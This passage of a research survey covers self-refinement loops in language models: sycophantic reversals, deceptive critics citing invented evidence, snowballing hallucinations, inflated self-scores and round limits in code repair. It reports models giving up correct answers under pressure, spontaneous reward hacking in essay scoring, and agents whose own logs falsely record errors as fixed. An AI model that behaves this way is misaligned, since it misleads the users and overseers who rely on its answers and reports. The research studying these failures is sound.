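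Zhang and colleagues also decoded the answer that Llama models favoured at each layer of the network. This provisional answer changed more often during self-correction (14.1%) than during the first attempt (8.3%). The follow-up messages "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" produced similar patterns in Llama 3 8B. The researchers suggest that the model treats the question as a denial, though the patterns might be similar for other reasons.

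Zhang and colleagues deleted parts of the conversation and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed, to see which text influenced it. When a model abandoned a right answer, the follow-up prompt was most often the strongest influence, whereas the original question mattered more when the model kept its answer. They call the first pattern prompt bias. It suggests a simple remedy, repeating the question after the follow-up prompt. This lowered the damage rate from 11.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 34.0% to 23.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 58.8% to 52.8% for Llama 3.1.

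Longer tasks gave models more ways to turn a success into a failure. In 134 simulated households, where a model completes chores by typing commands, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2% after it criticised its first attempt and tried again. On the second attempt, it failed at 76.6% of the chores it had completed on the first. In one case, a model had to put two pillows on a sofa and succeeded by carrying them one at a time. When it tried again, it attempted to save effort by picking up both at once, which the simulation does not allow.

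### Newer models under mistaken pressure

Models released since then still abandon some right answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions with a note that attributed a wrong answer to an AI, an expert, a student or the majority. On questions it answered correctly without the note, GPT-5.4 switched to the note's wrong answer 10.1% of the time. The rate was 14.2% for a Claude model, 25.2% for Gemma 4 31B and 27.5% for Qwen3 32B, each measured on the questions that model answered correctly without the note. The expert label had the strongest effect on all four.

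The questions were hard, with accuracy between 43% and 59% without a note, so some of the switches may have been guesses that changed by chance. But the switch rates leave out cases where the note pushed a model towards some other wrong answer, which can be common. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received all the evidence needed to answer a question, but a user insisted on a wrong answer. gpt-oss lost 67 of the 468 answers it otherwise got right, but it adopted the user's answer in only 19 of those cases and declined to answer in 34. Overall, accuracy fell by 12.6 points for gpt-oss and 32.9 for Nemotron.

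*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested models with feedback that did not depend on whether their answers were correct. When told they were wrong, the models abandoned 22–32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. The paper concludes that the models treat negative feedback as an instruction to change the answer. The effect was strongest after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

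*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tried to separate the effect of telling a model its answer is wrong from the effect of the rest of the criticism. GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 right answers when asked "Are you sure?", but none when the criticism addressed its reasoning without calling the answer wrong. Further comparisons suggested that the phrase "you previously evaluated incorrectly" caused the changes. With only 20 answers per model, the rates are very uncertain, but the result suggests that a critic could do less damage by describing a possible problem without declaring the draft wrong.

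Coding agents react to mistaken complaints in a similar way. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. An agent could make these edits without explicitly agreeing with the complaint. Some edits only wasted time, while others introduced bugs into working code.

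### Invented evidence and deliberate deception

The reviser receives only the critic's text, in which an honest mistake can look the same as a lie, so it usually cannot tell them apart. A critic may also base its comments on web pages, documents or other models' output. If the reviser acts on every criticism, someone who controls one of those sources may be able to influence the revision without access to the reviser.

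Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured how well revisers withstand incorrect criticism in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*. They told the reviser to assess the feedback critically and to change its answer only when the feedback justified it. Even so, a bare message that the answer looked wrong cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 98% to 93%.

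Other critics invented evidence, such as studies and statistics that did not exist. In one version, the critic objected only to right answers. Every point of lost accuracy was then damage, so dividing the loss by the starting accuracy gives the damage rate:

| Model | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 38% | 55% |
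| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 63% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 7% | 15% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, resisted wrong criticism far better than the others, though less well on the hardest questions. Ming and colleagues found no consistent difference between citing invented studies and using a more conversational style, with rhetorical questions to sow doubt. But the conversational style did more damage to the reasoning models on every test, raising o4-mini's damage rate on the pronoun puzzles from 7% to 21%.

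A better critic can also be more convincing when its evidence is false. Qwen's accuracy on the school science questions fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when another copy of Qwen objected to every answer with invented evidence, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 was the critic.

Critics that cited real web pages had the largest effect, and the accuracy of most models fell by more than 50%. But Ming and colleagues built this test from questions for which searches had repeatedly found plausible support for another answer. One question was which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The expected answer was plastic bottles, but the critic pointed out that aluminium production uses a material made from crude oil. Switching to aluminium cans could reflect a reasonable reading of the question, so not every changed answer in this test is a failure.

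When the critic objected in all four rounds, GPT-4o and Qwen often switched repeatedly from right to wrong and back, as a model would if it changed its answer whenever someone called it wrong. The most common patterns for o4-mini did not show this alternation.

### Good feedback that models fail to use

Models can also fail to follow correct criticism. *Feedback Friction* (2025) studied this under nearly ideal conditions. A model attempted a problem, and a second model, which had the right answer and a full solution where one existed, explained what had gone wrong. The first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

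Good feedback helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 96.5% on GPQA, compared with about 47% and 86% when it was told only whether its answers were right. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback.

The researchers had o4-mini classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the version and the test, it labeled 62.8% to 100% of them as resistance to feedback, and most of the rest as poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. "Resistance" here means only that the model failed to incorporate the feedback accurately, so it can include cases where the model tried to make the correction but couldn't.

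The models' agreement with the feedback did not predict what they did next. When asked, they answered in more than 95% of cases that they understood the feedback and in more than 96% that they would update their view, including cases where they then failed to use it.

Confidence was a better predictor. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the *semantic entropy*:

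*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability of group *i*. *H* is zero if all 50 answers agree, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. Feedback fixed almost none of the errors when entropy was low and 40% to 80% when it was high. The way entropy was measured may explain part of this link, because the model had already read the feedback when it produced the 50 answers. Repeating the same wrong answer therefore counted both as high confidence and as a failure to change.

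The researchers generated 25 new answers with more randomness and discarded any that the model had already tried. Accuracy rose but remained below the target. This method also needed the answer key to establish that the discarded answers were wrong.

### How one model can do both

A model's reaction to criticism depends partly on its confidence in the draft, which is an imperfect guide to whether the draft is correct. Suppose a model changes an answer only when it is unsure, and it is unsure about 20 of its 80 right drafts and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. If a critic objects to all 100, the model abandons 20 right answers and keeps 10 wrong ones. Even if it corrects the other 10 wrong answers, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The errors it keeps would probably include many of the self-consistent ones described earlier, which a model repeats every time it answers.

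*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports two opposing biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Once the models had chosen an answer, they became more confident in it and less willing to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted the answer, compared with advice that supported it. The first bias can make a model keep a wrong answer despite valid criticism, and the second can make it give up a correct answer when the criticism is wrong.

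*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how four small models react to wrong suggestions and to evidence for the right answer. When a model was right, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer, presented either on its own or as the user's opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

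| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with the note | Wrong answers corrected with the note as the user's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned right answers after criticism without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers after criticism with evidence. The two columns cover different questions, and the ones a model gets wrong may be harder to answer even with a note. Still, these models clearly did not limit their changes to cases where the criticism was well supported.

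Training a model to keep its right answers under pressure can make it less likely to correct its wrong ones. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 this way, the share of right answers it abandoned on a fact-checking test fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training the model for both goals at once reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it. The parts of the network that drove the two behaviours overlapped substantially, which may be why changing one often changed the other.

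Zhang and colleagues also trained models on a handful of conversations in which a right answer stayed right, and again the models corrected fewer wrong answers afterwards. None of the three models they tested abandoned any right answers on the yes-or-no questions after training, so the remaining change in accuracy gives the repair rate. This rate fell only slightly for GPT-4o, from 29% to about 25%, but it fell from about 52% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from about 68% to 2% for Llama 3.1. Llama kept its right answers mainly because it stopped changing its answers.

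Instructions to stand firm can have a similar effect on coding agents. In *Thinking-in-Bets*, such rules made one model leave the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. The paper's method, also called Thinking-in-Bets, has the agent record separate claims about its work, including which requirements it has finished, before it replies to a complaint. This cut the rate of unnecessary edits after mistaken complaints to between 23% and 50%, and the agent still tried to fix the code after all 11 valid reports in the test.

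## How an early error survives and gains credibility over later rounds

When a round leaves an error in place, later rounds can make it harder to remove. The reviser may add text that depends on the error. The critic may score the draft higher because the wording around the error has improved. The reviser may also repeat the error because it is already in the prompt.

### What passes from round to round

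Some loops carry over only the latest draft, while others also carry over earlier drafts and the criticism of them. In the invented median example, a mistaken objection led the reviser to break a working function. If the next prompt includes only the new version, nothing in it shows that the function once worked. A prompt with the whole history contains the working version, but also the objection and the revision made in response. Outdated evidence can also mislead the reviser, as when an old test result leads it to "fix" a bug it has already removed.

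An error can persist even when the model sees only the current draft and not the earlier rounds. Suppose the first draft of a market report gives a company's sales as $40 million instead of $14 million. In round one, the critic's feedback calls for more analysis, and the reviser adds a growth rate calculated from the wrong figure. In round two, the reviser adds a recommendation to invest, based on that growth rate. A critic that compares the three passages will find that they agree. If it flags the recommendation, the reviser may rewrite that passage and leave the sales figure unchanged.

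### Text that builds on a mistake

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an early description of this process within single answers. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before explaining, so any explanation that supported a wrong answer had to be false. When asked whether 9677 is prime, for example, GPT-4 said it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

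The researchers then asked about the false claims in separate conversations. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, including the claim that 13 divides 9677. The researchers concluded that the models had made these claims to stay consistent with a wrong answer, not because they lacked knowledge. The percentages may somewhat overstate what the models knew, because every claim in the second test was false and a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed most of the errors, but in about 95% of the answers that were still wrong, one false step led to another.

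More recently, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined longer answers from openly available models and found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 for the one with 8 billion. Both probabilities fell as the models grew, from 74% to 29% after a supported claim and from roughly 80% to 50% after an unsupported one (calculated from the ratios). These falls count against Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The rising ratio shows that a first unsupported claim made more difference to what followed in the larger models.

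Some of this link could exist because false claims cluster around details the model knows little about. The link remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, which rules out differences between whole topics as the explanation, but not differences between parts of one topic.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between sampled answers, the usual warning sign of a false claim. It was also 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. A check that relies on disagreement would therefore miss more of the later false claims, which were nearly four times as common as first ones.

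#### Errors that raise the rate of later errors

In the market report, the later mistakes follow logically from the first. Earlier errors can also make a model less accurate on steps that do not depend on them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The prompt listed words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

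Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that contained errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*.

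Increasing model size mostly solved the separate problem of long histories. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but they still got worse when earlier answers contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a wrong answer is more likely after a series of wrong answers.

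Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on did not show the effect, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, so they may have worked out each turn afresh. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, but prompting them to check their own answers did not fully solve it. The experiment gives reason to expect the effect in refinement loops that carry over a long history of failed attempts, but it does not show how large the effect would be, because the models were adding numbers rather than revising a draft.

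#### Earlier replies against visible evidence

A model can also give too much weight to its own earlier text even when the prompt still contains evidence against that text. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models video frames, a question and several clues that together identified one answer. The clues came either in a single list or one per turn, with the model replying after each turn, often with a guess. Although the frames stayed in the prompt throughout, average accuracy fell from 50.0% with the list to 39.3% with separate turns. Every model did worse with separate turns, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, although o3 lost only 3.9 points.

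Deleting the model's earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points in the six models tested this way. Planting a wrong guess in the conversation lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Repeating the full question in the last turn also helped, so the earlier replies were not the only cause of the errors.

Suresh and colleagues then greyed out the frames that contained the evidence. Accuracy fell much less when the clues came turn by turn than when they came together, which means the final answers in the turn-by-turn version had depended less on the video. In all seven models tested, the same frames mattered more again when the researchers deleted the earlier replies.

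### Scores that rise while the draft stays wrong

A loop needs the critic to keep objecting for as long as an error remains. The founding measurement of how critics' scores drift is *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), on models that are now old. It calculates self-bias as an average over a set of outputs:

self-bias = (1/*n*) Σ (*ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *ŝ*ᵢ is the score the model is expected to give output *i*, and *s*ᵢ is that output's true quality. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so Xu and colleagues also measured how skewed the differences are.

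The experiments tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE over up to ten rounds. The tasks were translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, writing a text that uses about 30 given words, and solving competition mathematics problems. Each model call included only the latest draft or feedback. A revision replaced the draft only if the model gave it a higher score.

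For translation, the score starts at 0 and loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one, with a minimum of −25. Xu and colleagues mostly estimated true quality with an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference translation. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations using the same rules as the models.

| Model | Human score, first draft | Human score, after ten rounds | Own score, first draft | Own score, after ten rounds | Self-bias, first draft | Self-bias, after ten rounds |
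| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores hardly changed, while all three models came to rate their translations as nearly perfect. (Gemini's first self-bias figure does not match the difference of 8.4 between its two scores, but the bias roughly doubles with either figure.) GPT-3.5's bias rose least because it had already rated its first drafts as nearly perfect.

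#### The diabetic mice

One of the Yoruba sentences reports that the speaker has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it and revised the translation twice:

| Version | GPT-4's description of the animals | Human score | GPT-4's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| After round 1 | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
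| After round 2 | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

All three versions mistranslate four-month-old mice as four rats and describe the animals as developing diabetes instead of recovering from it. The revisions instead changed phrases such as "At this point", which became "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added", which became "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". GPT-4 first scored the translation as poor, in agreement with the human score. Two rounds later it gave a perfect score to a sentence with the same errors, and a loop that stops when the critic finds no errors would have returned that sentence.

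GPT-4 improved the translation when the feedback was accurate. Xu and colleagues repeated the example with a separate program that could see the reference translation and reported only the place, type and severity of each error. The human score rose to −2 after one round and −1 after two.

#### Why the scores rise

Style partly explains how an early error survives and gains credibility. Over the rounds, the output of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved on an automatic measure of fluency and clarity, but the quality of the translations did not improve. Xu and colleagues also asked the three models to rewrite 100 translations by another system in their own words, without trying to correct them. The rewriting made the translations worse, but the models rated them as better. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before the rewriting, so these two models were not giving high scores to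 everything.

The acceptance rule also pushes the scores up. A critic that picks scores between −25 and 0 at random would give the first draft −12.5 on average. If the loop keeps a revision only when it scores higher, after ten rounds it holds the draft with the highest of eleven random scores, which averages about −2.1. The measured self-bias has grown by more than ten points, even though this critic has no preference for any style.

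Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows this selection effect without any refinement. Llama 2 wrote several translations of each sentence and chose the one it scored highest. Its self-bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. The amplification in the refinement loop therefore probably comes from both changed wording and selection, and the user receives the overrated draft in either case.

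A model's scores for its own text can also rise faster than the quality does, even when the text is improving. On the word-coverage task, GPT-3.5 used all the required words in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% by the fifth round. Its own estimate rose faster, and there was little further improvement after the fifth round. Self-bias also grew in mathematics.

Self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, but kept growing in the two smaller versions.

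#### Essays that please only the critic

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar gap in a loop without an acceptance rule. Each revision replaced the draft whatever its score, so selection cannot explain the gap. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They started with 23 college application essays written by people, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both critic and reviser for five rounds. Three people rated each version on the critic's ten-point scale, and no rater saw two versions from the same series.

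With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores were similar to the human ratings for the original essays but then climbed well above them, and the human ratings fell in the last round. The critic's scores and human ratings continued to rise together on grammar and punctuation, but the human ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. With GPT-4, the critic's scores were also too high, though the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

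When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the same essays one at a time, without the earlier exchanges, its scores stayed close to the human ones. They also varied how many past rounds the critic and the reviser could see. When both saw the same number, the critic's scores diverged from the human ratings, and more so with three past rounds than with one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two calls to the same model, given the same text, misread the scoring guide in the same way. They tested only 23 essays, so this remains a hypothesis.

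#### Newer evidence on self-bias

Later work has also found that revisions focus on wording over substance. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues describe a test of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in faithfulness to the original meaning were smaller and less consistent. The revisions moved the text towards the reviser's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors.

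*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models defend their own drafts against good corrections and found no sign that they do. Four mid-tier models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, accepted or rejected edits to drafts that broke an instruction, such as one to write in capitals. A program had already confirmed that each edit fixed the problem. The models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher for models judging edits to their own drafts.

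This does not contradict Xu and colleagues, because judging one proposed fix to a clear rule is different from scoring a text's overall quality round after round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists growing self-bias as a known flaw, citing Xu and colleagues. None of these later works repeats the ten-round measurement on the current leading models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

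Newer experiments support having the critic work in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts, and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the session that produced the work scored 21.7%. A single review in that original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly different from the new-session score, so most of the loss came from reviewing twice in the same conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that in another of Song's experiments, a second round of review raised false alarms by 62%.

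### Revisers that write the same error again

The bug-fixing loops described earlier often went in cycles, but a reviser can also keep repeating the same wrong answer. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten attempts to repair their own faulty Python and Java programs. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain in tests passed. Among the runs that never produced a working program, the model wrote the same wrong program in all ten attempts about 38% of the time when the prompt carried the criticism without the history, and about 49% of the time when it included the full history.

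Overall, the history made no clear difference to the share of programs repaired, but it lowered that share by 7.5 percentage points on APPS-Comp, a set of competition problems.

Repetition may be both a cause of failure and a symptom of a problem the model cannot solve. The researchers had each model write several first programs for every task. A faulty program was 36 times as likely to be fixed if another first program for the same task had passed. If none had passed, ten attempts seldom helped, as one would expect from the self-consistent errors described earlier. Reasoning models may benefit more from later rounds. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over rounds of feedback, while models without reasoning levelled off early.

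#### Copying a failed action

Why would a model repeat something that the prompt describes as a failure? Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six very small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to call software tools or repair short programs. Gumaan measured how the record of a failed action changed the chance of repeating it:

corrective gain = log(probability of the action before the attempt) − log(probability after the failure is in the prompt)

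If the record of a failed action helps, the model becomes less likely to repeat that action, and the gain is positive. The gain was negative for all six models. When Gumaan compared four possible actions, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 6% to 54%.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the action without reporting whether it had worked. The presence of the action's text in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect, and the news of the failure had only a small influence, so the models were mainly copying. Error messages about faulty programs did make the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the tendency to copy was stronger.

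Telling the models not to repeat the action did not help, perhaps because the instruction had to mention the action again. Deleting the failed attempt and starting over made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it restored the prompt that had produced the failure. Replacing the action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, and when the models always chose the most likely next word, they stopped repeating the failed action word for word. Larger models may copy less, so the figures should not be applied to the programs in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*.

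In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) models agents' retries mathematically. In the model, each step of a task has some probability of failing, and a failed attempt left in the prompt raises that probability in the next attempt. Yang fitted the model to published results on software engineering tasks and found that the failure rate per step was 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt. In a ten-step task, raising the rate per step from 1% to 7.1% would lower the chance of success from about 90% to 48%.

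Tasks that remain unsolved after a first attempt are harder than average, so the fit is not evidence that the failed attempt caused the later failures. Separating the two explanations requires running the same retries with and without the history of the failed attempt.

### When a record of past errors helps

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compared agents' retries at fixing real bugs in Python software with and without the full history of their failed attempt. Agents edited a file that needed changing in 84.5% of retries with the history and 67.4% without it. About 39% of retries with the history succeeded, compared with about 30% without it.

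Once an agent had edited the right file, though, its chance of success was almost the same with the history (46.4%) as without it (44.3%). The history mainly made agents edit more often. It opened with a statement that the previous attempt had failed, which the plain retry prompt did not include, and this alone might explain the extra edits.

How the record describes an error also affects how well a later model does. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event, before GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over. The new model got 66% of the next few entries right when a truthful note named the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note contained no information.

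The researchers also rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong value in the plan. The share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%. The correct value was in the prompt both times, but in the rewritten history the work appeared to be already done. In a second experiment, the task completion rate was 45% when a message truthfully reported that a change to a database had failed, and 28% when the message falsely reported that the change had succeeded.

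Such false records also arise when no experimenter introduces them. In 393 of the 1,074 original planning runs that agents declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully entered. A loop that summarises its history to save space can create the same problem if the summary lists a requested correction as made when the draft still contains the error.

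Agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Partial recovery was no better than none, possibly because one remaining error can block a task. Easier tasks probably explain part of the higher success rate after full recovery, since they make both recovery and success more likely.

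### Delayed correction among several agents

When several agents work at once, an error can spread before a critic agent checks it. Suppose one agent wrongly reports that a software library has a certain function. A second agent writes code that calls the function, and a third writes instructions for the code. If the critic rejects the report only after the others have finished, correcting the report doesn't fix the code or the instructions, and other agents may already have used either one.

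A late correction can also overshoot. Let *x* be the distance between the group's average belief and the truth, and suppose that each correction removes a share *k* of the distance measured two steps earlier:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *kx*ₜ₋₂

If the distance has been 1 for three steps and *k* is 0.8, the next values are 0.2, −0.6 and −1.4. Because the corrections respond to old information, they continue after the original error has gone and push the group into the opposite error. In this equation, the swings die out if *k* is below about 0.618 and grow if it is above. Groups of agents running on openly available models have shown these swings when each agent held a degree of belief for or against a claim, but not when they gave factual answers grounded in evidence.

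## Limiting the number of rounds

The simplest way to limit the harm from repeated refinement is to cap the number of rounds. A cap limits the computation used and the number of chances to spoil a correct draft. It does not change the repair rate or the damage rate, so each round that runs is as risky as before.

The hypothetical critic from earlier leads the model to fix 30% of wrong drafts and damage 5% of right ones in each round. With this critic, a cap of one round can help or hurt, depending on the starting accuracy. If accuracy starts at 90%, stopping after one round limits the loss to 1.5 points, compared with 4.3 if refinement continues indefinitely. If it starts at 60%, stopping after one round gains 9 points but gives up another 17. Constant rates move accuracy steadily towards its long-run limit, so accuracy is highest with either no rounds or as many as possible. A cap in between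 makes sense only if the rates change from round to round or if later rounds improve accuracy too little to justify running them.

Cost alone often justifies a cap. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) measured three models and found that each round improved the output less than the last, while the number of tokens (word fragments) and the price rose roughly linearly. Under those conditions, the best policy is to stop at a threshold that stays the same in every round, and this did better than a fixed number of rounds. In the invented loop that starts at 60%, the first four rounds add 9.0, 5.9, 3.8 and 2.5 points of accuracy. Someone who thinks a round must add at least 3 points to justify its cost would stop after the third.

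### Loops that receive real error messages

Most of the detailed evidence on limiting rounds comes from programming, where a tool can run the code and send any errors back to the model for revision. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested five such tools, one of them in two versions, for up to ten rounds with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the average relative increase in completed tasks over the previous round, so a rise from 10% to 20% of tasks counts as a 100% increase.

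| Tool and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
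| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The first three or four rounds brought most of the gain. But OpenCodeInterpreter would have done almost as well with a cap of one round when it had the tests from the start, while plain chat was still improving noticeably in round four. For a given tool, the three models' curves had similar shapes even when they started at different levels, which suggests that the tool's design and feedback affect the best cap more than the model does. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, so small differences between late rounds may be due to chance.

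In the version with the 871% increase, the model first saw the tests when its program failed them. The first round therefore gave it part of the task description, and most of the increase does not reflect skill at repair. The word-coverage task in Self-Refine had the same problem.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short Python exercises. When a model's program failed its tests, the model received the program and the error message and tried again, up to four times. The averages below and the share of failures repaired in each round combine the results for all seven models.

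| | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, programs passing | 80.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| HumanEval, remaining failures repaired | | 34% | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| MBPP, programs passing | 66.0% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| MBPP, remaining failures repaired | | 45% | 19% | 13% | 4% |

Two rounds delivered 76% to 95% of the gain from four, depending on the model and test set. The repair rate fell over successive rounds, probably because the easiest repairs came first. At a constant rate of 34% per round, four rounds would have repaired 81% of the HumanEval failures, but they repaired 52%.

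The type of error message also affected the repair rate. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, an error whose message identifies the name. They repaired only about 45% of programs that ran but returned a wrong result, where the message gives little information about the cause. Some of the gain was unrelated to reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score was low partly because Arimbur's software sometimes failed to extract the code from its responses.

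These curves cannot fall, because Arimbur used the same tests to supply the error messages and decide the score, and a program left the loop once it passed. The damage rate was therefore zero by design. The front-loaded gains in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* also came from repairing programs that had failed. A loop that relies on self-criticism can change a correct answer to a wrong one, so a finding that three rounds are enough with a compiler or tests is no reason to allow three rounds of self-criticism.

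### Loops without error messages

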